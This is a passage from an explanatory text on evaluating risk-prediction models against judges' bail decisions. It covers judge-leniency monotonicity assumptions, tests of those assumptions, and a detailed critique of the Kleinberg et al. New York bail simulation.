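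Edward Vytlacil proved in 2002 that monotonicity is equivalent to a common ordering with different cut-offs. As Coulibaly and colleagues write the result, translated here into acceptances, every defendant has a position V, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

D = 1 exactly when V ≤ p(J),

where p(J) is the acceptance rate of the assigned judge. A defendant at position 0.75 goes free before any judge who releases more than 75% of people and to jail before any judge who releases fewer.

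Cut-offs on a common ordering produce nested groups. To show the converse, suppose three judges would release 50%, 70% and 90% of defendants, and each would release everyone whom a stricter colleague would. We can label each defendant with the lowest acceptance rate among the judges who would release them. Half of the defendants get the label 50, another 20% get 70, another 20% get 90, and the 10% whom nobody would release come last. The labels give a common ordering, and each judge releases everyone up to a cut-off on it. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023) use the same construction in a proof in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*.

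The assumption can hold even if the judges' shared ordering of defendants is a poor one. Judges who all ranked defendants by how politely they spoke would satisfy it, though their ranking might have little to do with risk. The ordering can also depend on information missing from the data, as long as every judge sees that information and weighs it the same way.

Contraction's bound concerns only q's cases, so it does not require the decision-makers to rank individuals the same way. To compare the model with a stricter human, the analyst needs only that person's acceptance rate and failure rate, whether or not that person would have released the same individuals as q.

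Shared ranking matters when an analyst subtracts one judge's results from another's to learn about the people they disagree on. Suppose q would release 900 of 1,000 comparable defendants and a strict judge would release 700. With a shared ranking, the difference is a specific group of 200 people whom only q would release. Without one, there could be 240 people whom only q would release, of whom 60 would fail, and 40 whom only the strict judge would release, of whom 20 would fail. Subtraction then gives 60 − 20 = 40 more failures for 200 more releases, or 20%, which is neither the first group's failure rate of 25% nor the second group's rate of 50%.

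This matters for extrapolation because the 40 people are among those whom q jailed. An analyst who started from 20% when estimating the risk of the defendants q jailed would greatly underestimate it. Some methods, such as that of Chen and colleagues, replace shared ranking with another condition when they estimate a single number. The problem did not arise in the earlier example, where a colleague released everyone, because a judge who releases everyone cannot jail a person whom someone else would release.

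### Different criteria and different skill

People who decide cases may not share a ranking, because they may weigh several criteria differently. Patent examiners assess usefulness, novelty and non-obviousness, and if two examiners weigh these differently, each will sometimes grant an application that the other would reject. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), a summary of research on courts, gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offences and lenient toward white-collar crime. If the type of offence is recorded, the analyst can assume a shared ranking within each type, but this does not address cases where judges differ over something unrecorded.

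Decision-makers may also differ in skill. Suppose two judges want to jail the riskiest 200 of 1,000 defendants. One jails exactly those 200, while the other jails 120 of them and 80 safer people by mistake. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, so a shared ranking would require them to release the same people, but each releases 80 people whom the other jails.

Differences in skill can be large. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that a 2022 study of radiologists by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that variation in skill accounts for about 40% of the variation in leniency. A radiologist who finds the images hard to read and worries about missing an illness has a reason to call more of them positive, so a high rate of diagnosis may reflect uncertainty as well as caution. If the same is true of judges, lenient and strict judges would differ in how well they use unobservables, which would also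 weaken the assumption behind transferring predictions.

### Average monotonicity

Economists have replied to these objections with a weaker condition, which Frandsen and colleagues call average monotonicity. As Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain it, the decision-makers who would accept a given case must have a higher average acceptance rate than those who would reject it, and this must hold for every case.

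Suppose five judges have acceptance rates of 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90%, and only those at 70%, 75% and 90% would release a certain defendant. Shared ranking fails because the judge at 80% would jail the defendant, but two judges who are stricter overall would not. Average monotonicity holds because the judges who would release the defendant have a mean acceptance rate of 78.3%, compared with 70% for those who would jail the defendant. Average monotonicity would fail for a defendant whom only the judges at 60% and 70% would release.

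The condition is enough to give a meaning to the slope that economists calculate from many judges, which is the number of additional failures per additional release. This slope is a weighted average of risk, and Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges* (2026), derives each case's weight:

weight = Cov(judge's acceptance rate, judge's decision in this case) / Var(judge's acceptance rate).

If only the three most lenient of the five judges would release a defendant, that defendant has a weight of 4. The two defendants in the previous paragraph have weights of 2 and −4. If a defendant with a negative weight would fail when released, that lowers the estimated risk. Average monotonicity guarantees that no weight is negative, so the slope is at least a proper weighted average of the risk of people whose release depends on which judge they get.

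Researchers normally cannot observe whether real judges satisfy either condition, because only one judge decides each case. Sigstad used courts where several judges vote on the same case. In the São Paulo Appeal Court, for example, Judges Castro and Coelho sat together on 59 cases. Coelho was stricter overall and voted more harshly than Castro in 14% of them, but Castro voted more harshly in 3%, and those cases violate shared ranking.

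| Share of cases in which | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared ranking fails for some pair of judges | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| average monotonicity fails | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| the most lenient judge is stricter than some colleague | 26% | 11% | 7% |
| the most lenient judge is stricter than the strictest one | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Number of cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |

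Shared ranking is clearly false in these courts, but the violations change the slope only slightly. The negative weights add up to 0.09 in São Paulo and 0.01 in the US Supreme Court. Suppose people who satisfy average monotonicity would fail 30% of the time and those who violate it 60%, a severe difference. Instead of 30%, the estimate would be 1.09 × 30% − 0.09 × 60% = 27.3% with the São Paulo weights and 29.7% with the US Supreme Court weights.

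The table's third row is more worrying for methods built around the most lenient judge. An analyst might compare q with the court's average to estimate the risk of people whom q releases and colleagues jail. That comparison assumes that no colleague would release anyone whom q jails. In São Paulo, the negative weights for this comparison total 0.18, and the same invented risks would make the estimate about 5.5 points too low. Comparing q with the strictest judge reduces the error to about 2 points, because a judge so much stricter than q rarely releases someone whom q jails.

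Judges on a panel also influence one another. If one judge sides with the prosecution in 50% of randomly assigned cases and another in 60%, they must disagree in at least 10% when each decides independently. Sigstad applied this reasoning to votes that São Paulo judges cast first, before hearing from colleagues, and found that pairs of judges should disagree in at least 7% of cases. When they voted on the same panel, they disagreed in 0.6%. The violation rates carry over to judges who sit alone only if panels suppress expected and unexpected disagreements in the same proportion. A planned experiment with Polish prosecutors, *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs* (2026), would test monotonicity with written case descriptions instead.

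Even if Sigstad's result holds for judges who sit alone, it concerns an average over contested cases, whereas someone evaluating a model needs to know the risk of the particular people whom the model would accept and q would not. Sigstad notes that the conventional estimate gives the most weight to cases with a middling chance of either decision and is unlikely to be what a policymaker wants. People whom every judge would jail get zero weight, so the average contains no information about them.

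### Testing the assumptions with ordinary records

Even when only one judge decides each case, analysts can look for patterns that the assumptions rule out. Frandsen and colleagues developed a test that does this. If two judges share a ranking and have the same acceptance rate, they would release exactly the same people, so their failure rates should differ only by chance. If one judge's acceptance rate is 2 percentage points higher, two judges with the same ranking would disagree about 2% of people, so their failure rates can differ by at most 2 points.

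To apply the test, the analyst calculates each judge's acceptance rate and failure rate and draws a smooth curve through the points. The data contradict the assumptions if the judges lie further from the curve than chance would explain, or if the failure rate on the curve rises or falls by more than one percentage point for each percentage-point increase in the acceptance rate. Suppose two judges each decide 5,000 cases and release 80% of the defendants, and their failure rates are 8% and 11%. Chance would almost never produce that gap with 5,000 cases each, but it could easily do so with 100.

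A rejection doesn't show which assumption failed. The cases may not have reached the judges at random, one judge may have offered better supervision, or the two may rank people differently. The test can also miss violations, for example when two judges release different people who happen to fail equally often.

Coulibaly and colleagues devised a stricter test after noticing that this one leaves some of the available information unused. For a bail court, their conditions come down to two: as the acceptance rate rises from judge to judge, neither the share of defendants who go free and fail nor the share who go free and behave may fall. If F(p) is the failure rate of judges with acceptance rate p, then for any higher rate p′,

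0 ≤ F(p′) − F(p) ≤ p′ − p.

The slope limits in the test by Frandsen and colleagues would allow F to fall by as much as p′ − p. Suppose a judge who releases 70% of defendants has a failure rate of 7.2%, and a comparable colleague who releases 80% has a failure rate of 6.5%. The slope of −0.07 is well within those limits, but it violates the new condition, because if the colleague had released everyone the stricter judge would release, at least the same 7.2% would have failed.

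Because sampling error produces small reversals like this, Coulibaly and colleagues estimate the acceptance rates, compare groups of judges at many different levels, and add up the squared reversals. They then generate artificial variations of the data to estimate how large the total would be by chance alone, and reject the assumptions if the observed total is larger. They applied the test to data from Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of bail and rejected the assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

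The test is "sharp", which means that if the true rates satisfy its conditions, the same data could have come from a court where all the assumptions hold, so no other test based on those data could rule the assumptions out. They may still be false, because a court where they fail could also have produced the same data.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose a check on average monotonicity alone, which takes the assignment and the exclusion restriction as given. The analyst chooses a yes-or-no feature fixed before assignment, such as a previous missed hearing, and calculates how many percentage points the share of defendants who have the feature and are released rises for each percentage-point rise in the release rate. Under average monotonicity, the result is a weighted share of contested defendants who have the feature, so it must lie between 0 and 1. The analyst can also use failure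 instead of the feature, which gives the slope described earlier.

Such a check can miss a lot, as it does with the pair of judges who would disagree about 240 and 40 people. Subtraction gave a failure rate of 20%, which lies between 0 and 1 even though one disagreement in seven went the unexpected way. The check would detect the problem if only 24 of the 240 people would fail but 28 of the 40 would, because the result would then be (24 − 28)/200 = −2%, which is impossible for a share. For the check to work, the unexpected disagreements must be frequent and involve people who are very different from the others. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore expect it to detect only gross violations.

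Sigstad was able to try several conventional tests on data where the answer was known, which is rarely possible. Sigstad removed the links between judges' votes on the same case, treated each vote as a separate case, and ran the tests that researchers use in ordinary courts. One test checks whether judges who are strict in other cases are also strict in a given category, such as drug cases. They were in every category, although shared ranking failed in 35% of the São Paulo cases. The test by Frandsen and colleagues rejected when Sigstad applied it to all panels together, but that version can also reject when shared ranking holds, if the effects of the decision differ between courts. When Sigstad applied it panel by panel, it detected no violations, even with simulated outcomes chosen to make the violations as harmful as possible. A court that passes these tests may therefore still have many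 judges who disagree in both directions.

### Choosing the most lenient person from noisy rates

All these methods start from acceptance rates that the analyst has to estimate, and the highest observed rate is probably due partly to luck, as with the fifty judges in the earlier example. If 20 judges would each release 80% of defendants in the long run and each hears 100 cases, the highest observed rate will be about 87% on average. An analyst who picks that judge as q will expect 13% of future cases to lack outcomes, when 20% will.

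The bound on q's own cases is still correct, because q rejected only 13 of these 100 people. The error appears when the analyst applies the result to the rest of the court. Suppose all 20 judges jail exactly the defendants who show an unrecorded warning sign. Across the court, 20% of defendants show it, and 40% of them would fail if released, compared with 10% of the others. If the court released everyone, 16% would fail. In q's caseload, only 13 people show the sign, so 13.9% would fail if everyone were released. Any model that has no information about the sign will therefore tend to look better on q's caseload than it would across the whole court.

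The analyst can correct for the selection by choosing q on one half of the data and computing the estimate on the other. With 50 cases per judge in each half, the chosen judge's acceptance rate will be about 90% on the first half and, on average, 80% on the second, the true rate. This leaves only 50 cases for the estimate. The analyst can recover some of the loss by swapping the halves and averaging the two results, though the chosen judge may differ between the halves.

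Pooling several lenient judges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The four judges out of 20 with the highest observed acceptance rates will together appear to accept about 85% of defendants, which is closer to the truth than 87% but still too high. If the analyst chooses the group on one half of the data and measures its acceptance rate on the other, that estimate is also right on average.

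A leave-one-out estimate calculates the judge's acceptance rate for each case from all the judge's other cases. If a judge released 87 of 100 people, the rate is 86/99 for someone who was released and 87/99 for someone who was jailed. The difference is tiny, but without this step every release slightly raises the rate of the judge who made it, so the measure of leniency partly reflects the private reasons for the release. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that this can distort a slope estimated from many judges with few cases each. By their rule of thumb, the share of the original selection bias that remains is roughly one divided by the F statistic, a measure of how much the judges' rates differ relative to chance, so about a fifth remains when F is 5.

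Dropping one case does almost nothing to correct for the selection of q, since a judge whose rate is 87% by chance still appears to release about 87%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues find that leaving the case out of the judge's rate but then subtracting a court average that includes it brings back a bias, typically in the opposite direction. They recommend an estimator that removes the case from both. If a judge takes every case in a shift, the analyst may need to leave out the whole shift, because its cases reached the judge together.

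Leave-one-out rates can also inflate a count of violations of shared ranking. If two judges have identical acceptance rates, removing a case on which they disagree makes the judge who was stricter in that case look more lenient overall, so every disagreement between them counts as a violation. Sigstad found that using leave-one-out rates raised the estimated share of cases with a violation only from 35% to 36% in São Paulo, because few judges there had nearly equal rates. In the Brazilian Superior Court, with only 76 cases, the share rose from 49% to 55%.

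## Judges and algorithms compared in bail decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to bail hearings in New York City, with the most lenient fifth of judges as q. The study's best-known claims come from a separate simulation in which an algorithm decides every case. According to the simulation, the city could have up to 24.7% fewer missed court dates with the same share of defendants in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with the same rate of missed dates. Unlike contraction, which uses only outcomes the courts recorded, the simulation has to fill in outcomes for people whom judges jailed.

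### The New York data

The records cover 1,460,462 cases from November 2008 to November 2013. No judge made a release decision in about half of them, for instance because the police had issued a ticket with a court date. Of the remaining 758,027 cases, the researchers held back 203,338 for the final version of the paper. The results in the 2017 working paper come from the other 554,689. A random 80% of these were available for building the algorithm, and the other 20%, or 110,938 cases, for testing it.

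A New York judge can release a defendant outright, set bail or refuse release. The study counts everyone who went free before trial as released, including people who paid bail, which gives a release rate of 73.6%. The outcome is a missed court date (called "crime" in the paper for convenience), because New York law, unlike that of most states, required judges to consider only the risk of flight. Of the released defendants, 15.2% missed a date, so the failure rate was about 11% of all defendants.

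The algorithm adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It was trained only on released defendants, using their current charge, criminal record, previous missed court dates and age. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whose risk scores were in the top 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

The judges may have recognized the risk and thought jail too harmful to impose anyway, so that figure doesn't prove they made a mistake. But a judge who reasons this way and then becomes stricter should begin by jailing the riskiest of the people still going free. Comparing lenient judges with strict ones shows whether this happens.

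### Contraction across five groups of judges

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. They kept the 577 of these combinations, or cells, that had at least five judges, with 313,601 cases in all, and sorted the cases in each cell into five groups by the judge's release rate. To check for random assignment, they predicted each defendant's risk from the case file and compared the groups' averages. They then shuffled the group labels 1,000 times to see how large the differences would be by chance. The real differences were no larger, and a separate check on high-risk defendants gave a similar result.

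The most lenient group of judges released 82.9% of defendants, or 829 of every 1,000. The second group released 763. To match that rate, contraction removes the 66 people with the highest scores from the 829, which reduces missed court dates by 20.1%. The second group jailed just as many people, but its failure rate was only 9.9% below that of the most lenient group.

The table gives each group's results, with falls in failures measured relative to the most lenient group's failure rate. The lottery column shows the average fall if a court picked the additional detainees at random from the people the most lenient group released. Jailing 66 of the 829, for example, would remove 8.0% of failures on average.

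| Group, by leniency | Release rate | Extra people jailed per 1,000 | Fall in failures: judges | Fall in failures: lottery | Fall in failures: algorithm | Extra people the algorithm must jail per 1,000 to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 76.3% | 66 | 9.9% | 8.0% | 20.1% | 28 |
| Third | 73.3% | 96 | 13.7% | 11.6% | 26.9% | 42 |
| Fourth | 69.4% | 135 | 20.6% | 16.3% | 34.9% | 68 |
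| Fifth | 60.6% | 223 | 30.7% | 26.9% | 49.8% | 112 |

On average across the four groups, the algorithm needs a little under half as many additional detentions as the judges do to match their results. The stricter judges beat the lottery by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The second group could have found all its additional detainees among the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only a third came from there. The rest had lower risk scores, some of them very low.

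Contraction leaves out the 17.1% of defendants whom the most lenient group jailed, some of whom an algorithm working alone would release. If the five groups are about equal in size, the most lenient group's failure rate was roughly 13%, so the algorithm's advantage over the second group is about 1.3 percentage points. If the algorithm alone would release a third of the people whom the lenient group jailed, or 5.7% of the caseload, their failure rate would have to be about 23 percentage points higher than that of the people who replace them in the contraction estimate to cancel this advantage. A gap that large is possible, but the judges would need a good deal of private information to produce it.

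The way the researchers grouped the judges is a more awkward problem. They calculated each judge's release rate from the same cases they then grouped by that rate, and a judge heard only a few dozen cases in a typical cell. If all caseloads were that size, chance alone would move a judge's rate by 5 to 7 points in either direction, and would put the fifth of judges with the highest rates an average of 7 to 10 points above the mean. The actual gap between the most lenient group and the overall release rate is about 9 points. Real caseloads were unequal, so the effect of chance is hard to calculate, but it may be large.

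Chance differences in caseloads would favor the algorithm. Judges with easy caseloads would land in the lenient group and lower that group's failure rate. Judges who happened to draw worrying defendants would jail more of them and look strict, without having lowered their threshold for detention. The strict group's extra detentions would then appear scattered across the risk scores and seem to achieve little. Grouping judges by their release rates in other months would largely remove the problem.

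### Whether lenient judges read defendants better

The combined record of the lenient judges and the algorithm could also look good because those judges are unusually skilled at spotting dangerous defendants whose files look harmless.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether lenient judges screen out more of the hidden risk than stricter judges do. They trained a model only on people released by the most lenient group of judges, then used it to predict failures among people released by stricter groups. If lenient judges had screened out more hidden risk, the stricter groups' defendants would have failed more often than predicted. These defendants failed about as often as predicted at every level of risk.

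The test also helps assess how well stricter judges choose which additional defendants to detain. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants with similar files, and 16 of the 80 fail, a rate of 20%. A strict judge releases 60 of a comparable 100. If 20% of those also fail, that is 12 people, so the 20 additional detentions prevented 4 failures, as many as would be expected from detaining 20 of the 80 at random. If the strict judge had instead detained 20 people with a 40% risk, that would have prevented 8 failures, and only 13% of the 60 released would have failed. Equal failure rates therefore suggest that stricter judges used little useful information from outside the file when choosing whom else to detain. The comparison does not cover defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, and who may have shown the most alarming signs that the file doesn't record.

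Another test compares the same judge's decisions across cells. If a judge releases more people in some months because the defendants seem safer in person, those defendants should miss court less often than their files predict. In a regression that controls for predicted risk, a release rate 10 points above the judge's own average went with a failure rate 0.12 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a judge in a generous mood would release some people with worse unrecorded signs, which would raise the failure rate and could cancel out the effect of safer defendants.

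To test more directly whether private information helps judges, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior. This "predicted judge" uses only the file and is not trained on who missed court. If courtroom impressions improve decisions, real judges should outperform it, but they did worse. When the researchers started from the lenient group's releases and jailed the people whom the algorithm rated most likely to be jailed, failures fell by 13.4% at the second group's release rate, compared with 9.9% for the judges. At the fifth group's rate, failures fell by 39.9%, compared with 30.7%.

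A prediction built from many judges' decisions averages out their quirks and might outperform individual judges for that reason alone. The researchers therefore built separate versions for individual judges with at least 5,000 cases, and these also did better than the actual decisions. They conclude that impressions from the courtroom add more noise than information. But the comparison uses the same leniency groups as before, so any distortion from luck affects it too.

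### Releasing people whom judges jailed

Contraction cannot show which jailed defendants a city could release to reduce its jail population. In the main simulation, the algorithm ranks all defendants and releases those with the lowest scores, including some whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed outcomes for these jailed defendants from released defendants with similar files. They fitted the imputation model to a separate 40% of the data so that the algorithm would not be evaluated against its own predictions.

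If the algorithm releases the same share of people as the judges, 73.6%, the failure rate falls from 11.3% to 8.5%, a 24.7% reduction. If it instead releases people until failures reach the judges' level, the share in jail drops from 26.4% to roughly 15%. The algorithm also does better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases in the test data.

At a fixed release rate, the new policy is a series of swaps. In each swap, the court jails a person scored as high-risk whom the judge released, and releases a person scored as low-risk whom the judge jailed. Most of the gain comes from jailing the high-risk people, whose outcomes were recorded because the judge released them. Outcomes for the people the judge jailed must be imputed. Partway through the series, the algorithm begins to release people of above-average risk, because jailing those with the highest scores still prevents so many failures.

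To see how much the imputed half matters, the researchers assumed the jailed defendants were riskier than their files suggest. Suppose that among 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 20%, judges release 70 on average, the most lenient group of judges releases 85, and the algorithm would release all 100. The outcomes of the first 70 are known. The lenient group's records support a 20% risk for the next 15, but nobody has outcomes for the last 15. The researchers multiplied the risk of these last 15 by a factor, up to the point where all of them fail. The 100 releases produce 20 failures with a factor of 1, 23 with a factor of 2, and 32 if all of the last 15 fail.

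| Risk of people whom even the lenient group would jail | Algorithm's failure rate at the judges' release rate | Reported reduction in failures | Reported reduction in detention at the judges' failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted from the file | 8.54% | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| 1.5 times as high | 8.72% | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| Twice as high | 8.90% | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| Three times as high | 9.26% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
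| Certain to fail | 10.49% | 14.4% | 18.5% |

The rates in the last row do not match the reported reductions. The judges' failure rate in the test data was 11.34%, so a rate of 10.49% would be a reduction of 7.5%, about half the reported 14.4%. The detention rate printed for the same case, 23.4%, implies a reduction of 11%, but the working paper reports 18.5%. The algorithm does better than the judges on either reading, but if the printed rates are correct, its worst-case advantage is smaller than reported.

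Even the bound in the last row assumes that the lenient group's records show the risk of people whom the average judge would jail, so the doubts about how the researchers formed that group apply here too. The claim about emptier jails is also more open to error than the claim about missed court dates, since every additional release needs an imputed outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues also considered a more modest policy that can be evaluated from recorded outcomes, without imputation. Under this policy, a warning appears when a judge is about to release someone above a chosen risk score. If judges obeyed every warning, one threshold would raise the detention rate by 2.9 percentage points and cut failures by 11.8%, and a lower threshold would raise it by 6.7 points and cut failures by 23.4%. The leniency groups were used only to suggest the thresholds. The results show that judges release many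 people who predictably miss court, though whether the reduction in failures is worth the additional jailing is a question of values.

### Judges' other aims

An algorithm that prevents more missed court dates than judges do may still make worse decisions if the judges also had other goals. Economists call this problem omitted payoff bias. A judge who releases someone likely to miss court and jails someone likely to commit a robbery will look incompetent in a study that counts only missed court dates, even where the law doesn't allow the judge to consider the risk of robbery.

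The New York records allow a partial answer because they include new arrests. In the simulation, ranking people by their risk of missing court also reduced new arrests by 11.1%, arrests for violent crime by 15.0%, and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. People who miss court are more likely than others to be arrested again, so a score that predicts missed court dates also partly predicts new arrests.

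An algorithm trained to predict one outcome only partly helps with others, so the choice of outcome still matters. When trained on murder, rape and robbery, the algorithm cut arrests for those crimes by 57.3% but reduced missed court dates by only 3.4%. These results also depend on imputation, perhaps more heavily than the headline figure does. Among the defendants judges jailed, 11.1% faced a charge of murder, rape or robbery, compared with 3.9% of those released. If judges notice signs of serious violence that the file omits, the imputed outcomes will be most misleading for these crimes.

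Judges may also want to avoid widening racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would have jailed, although the algorithm did not use race. When the researchers required the algorithm to jail no more people from either group than the judges had, the reduction in failures barely changed, from 24.68% to 24.64%. With equal release rates for all groups, the algorithm reduced failures by 23.0%, and the Black and Hispanic share of those jailed fell to 82.0%.

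Other aims can't be measured with the available data. A judge might release a parent or someone with a steady job because jail would do them unusual harm, but the records don't include family or employment. To address these aims, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which researchers gave statistical bail guidelines to eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, and followed 1,920 cases. The judges who received the guidelines made more decisions in line with them. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims correctly would have ignored the guidelines.

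That argument assumes that judges follow advice because it improves their predictions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail cases in which some judges' decisions came with an algorithm's recommendation and others did not. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This pattern is consistent with recommendations reducing the blame judges face when a release goes wrong. If so, the Philadelphia judges may have changed their decisions even though they had not been wrong about risk before.

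### Finding mistakes without knowing a judge's preferences

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) tests whether any reasonable set of preferences would explain a judge's decisions, rather than checking a list of possible aims one by one. The method tests each judge separately and does not require knowing how that judge weighs a missed court date against a needless detention.

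Suppose again that a failure carries a loss of 1 and detaining a harmless person carries a loss of c. Releasing someone with risk p has an expected loss of p, and jailing that person has an expected loss of c(1 − p). The judge should therefore release anyone whose p is below c/(1 + c), which is one third when c = 0.5. Based on everything the judge knows, including unobservables, everyone released should have a risk below the threshold and everyone jailed a risk above it.

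The threshold c constrains average failure rates even if an analyst doesn't know its value. Among defendants to whom the same threshold applies, no type of defendant the judge released can fail more often than any type the judge jailed would have failed if released. If one does, no value of c can explain the decisions, and the judge must have misjudged how the features in the file relate to risk.

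The failure rate of jailed defendants is unknown, but the records of more lenient judges can help estimate it. In a simple example, defendants are either young with a previously missed court date or older without one.

1. The judge releases some of the young defendants, and 45% of them fail.
2. Of every 100 older defendants, the judge releases 60, of whom 6 fail, and jails 40.
3. A lenient colleague with randomly assigned cases releases 95 of every 100 older defendants, of whom 12 fail.
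4. Even if the colleague's 5 remaining defendants would all have failed, at most 17 of every 100 older defendants are failures.
5. Six of those 17 are already among the judge's releases, so at most 11 of the 40 jailed defendants would have failed, or 27.5%.

The judge released people who failed 45% of the time and jailed people who would have failed at most 27.5% of the time. No single risk threshold could justify both the releases and the detentions. The calculation assumes that defendants are randomly assigned to judges and that outcomes do not depend on the judge. It doesn't assume that the two judges rank defendants the same way, and it holds even if the judge saw unrecorded information.

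The test requires the analyst to state which features may change the threshold itself, through the judge's preferences, and which may matter only through risk. If the analyst allows age to change the threshold, because a judge may reasonably think jail is worse for the young, then the analyst must test young and old defendants separately, and the contradiction in the example disappears. An analyst who lets every feature change the threshold will almost never detect a mistake.

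Rambachan applied the method to New York City's bail decisions and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes. The figure is a minimum because the method resolves uncertainty about the missing outcomes and the threshold in each judge's favor, so the other judges may also predict poorly. The figure doesn't measure how much better an algorithm would do. But it answers the objection about other aims more fully than the checks on arrests and race can, if one accepts the analyst's list of features that may affect the threshold.

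### Bail amounts, jail space and changes over time

Judges' mistakes about what defendants can pay do not seem to explain why high-risk defendants are released. Such mistakes are possible because judges often set an amount of bail instead of simply releasing or jailing someone. A judge may have meant to keep a risky defendant in jail but not expected the family to find the money. But among defendants released with no payment required, the riskiest 1% missed court 59.2% of the time, slightly more than the 56.3% for the riskiest 1% of all released defendants.

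Bail also complicates the imputed outcomes. Defendants who have paid bail lose the money if they don't appear, so the records of released defendants reflect that incentive. Simulating a jailed defendant's release assumes that the court could set some condition under which that person would behave like similar people who went free. This may not be true of a defendant too poor to pay any meaningful amount. Contraction doesn't need this assumption, because everyone it counts was released on terms that a judge set.

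A full jail may force judges to release people they consider dangerous. An algorithm that ignored the lack of space would have an unfair advantage, so Kleinberg and colleagues made their algorithm match the judges' release rate in every borough and every three-month period. Its failure rate rose only from 8.54% to 8.61%. They also checked whether its predictions went out of date by training it on cases up to 2012 and testing it on the first months of 2013, and the failure rate was 8.51%.

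### The national data

New York might be unusual, so the researchers repeated the simulation with 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. In most of these counties, judges are supposed to consider public safety as well as flight risk, so a failure means either a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges released 61.6% of defendants, and 18.9% of all defendants failed.

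The algorithm could reduce failures by 18.8% at the judges' release rate, or detention by 24.5% at the judges' failure rate. The researchers held its release rate equal to the judges' within each county and year. Otherwise it could have improved its results by releasing everyone in low-risk counties and detaining everyone in high-risk ones, which no local judge could do. As in New York, a model that predicted the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves.

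The national data do not identify judges, so nobody could group them by leniency or run contraction. The national study therefore repeats only the part of the New York analysis that relies on imputed outcomes, and it lacks the lenient judges' records that limited the error from a wrong imputation in New York. The study is evidence that the pattern in the files is widespread, but it adds little on whether judges outside New York have useful private information.

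### From a simulation to a courtroom

In the simulations, judges do whatever the algorithm recommends. Kleinberg and colleagues present the results as a measure of the possible gains, and say that only a trial could show the effect of a real tool. If judges overruled the tool, the gains would shrink or grow depending on how well they chose when to do so.

Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on the study, later reported in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that some criminal justice tools predicted no better than the judges they were supposed to correct, and that others produced racially unequal results. They blame the way the tools were built more than the technology. Developers train a tool on whatever outcome the records contain, though it may be only part of what judges are trying to achieve, and they overlook information that judges have and the data lack.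 Developers also design the tool as if it would make the decision itself, when a person does. Agencies that buy such tools have little incentive to check for these problems because regulation is weak.

The tools in use are also simpler than the algorithm in the bail study. Most resemble a short scoring sheet, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts. New York's judges already had such a sheet, with six questions about matters such as the defendant's address and earlier warrants, so the bail study compares the algorithm with judges who had that help. Felony defendants whom the sheet did not recommend for release missed court 16% of the time, compared with 11% for felony defendants overall. In the quarter the algorithm rated riskiest, the rate was 30.5%, about twice the average for released defendants.

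Simplicity doesn't explain all of the disappointment. The researchers estimate that a logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, would have achieved about four fifths of the algorithm's gains. The algorithm's accuracy was also unremarkable by the usual measure, the chance that a person who failed has a higher score than a person who did not. It was 0.707, within the range of 0.64 to 0.73 that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite for six pretrial tools. That measure covers only released defendants. It also doesn't account for how well judges already decide, which matters because even a weak score would help judges who released people at random, while no score could help judges who ranked everyone perfectly.

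Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results in studies that compare algorithms with judges. Where courts have introduced a tool, they find at most modest effects, partly because judges often override its advice. A large gain in a simulation is compatible with a small one in a courtroom because the simulation replaces the judge, while a deployed tool changes the outcome only when its advice differs from what the judge would have decided and the judge follows it.

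## Bounds on the failure rate from several decision-makers

A lenient judge's records can be used to bound a model's failure rate within a range, such as 5.0% to 8.0% in the running example. If a court assigns cases to its judges at random, another judge's records can sometimes narrow that range, even if that judge released fewer people.

### Two limits from each judge

Random assignment gives every judge comparable defendants, so the model's failure rate, P(A = 1, Y = 1), would be the same in every judge's caseload, apart from chance. An analyst can therefore use each judge's records to calculate bounds on the same unknown rate.

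Take the defendants in judge j's caseload whom the model would release. Some of them went free and failed. The model would have released them too, so its failure rate is at least their share of all cases. Others went free and behaved, and they cannot be among the model's failures. This gives

lower limit = P(A = 1, D = 1, Y = 1 | J = j),

upper limit = P(A = 1) − P(A = 1, D = 1, Y = 0 | J = j).

Since each judge's limits hold, the true rate lies between the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits.

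Suppose the model would release defendants in 80% of all cases, and two judges, Adams and Baker, hear cases from the same pool. The table covers only the defendants the model would release, and its figures are shares of all cases.

| | Released and behaved | Released and failed | Jailed, outcome unknown | Model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Baker | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.23 |
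| Both together | | | | 0.08 to 0.22 |

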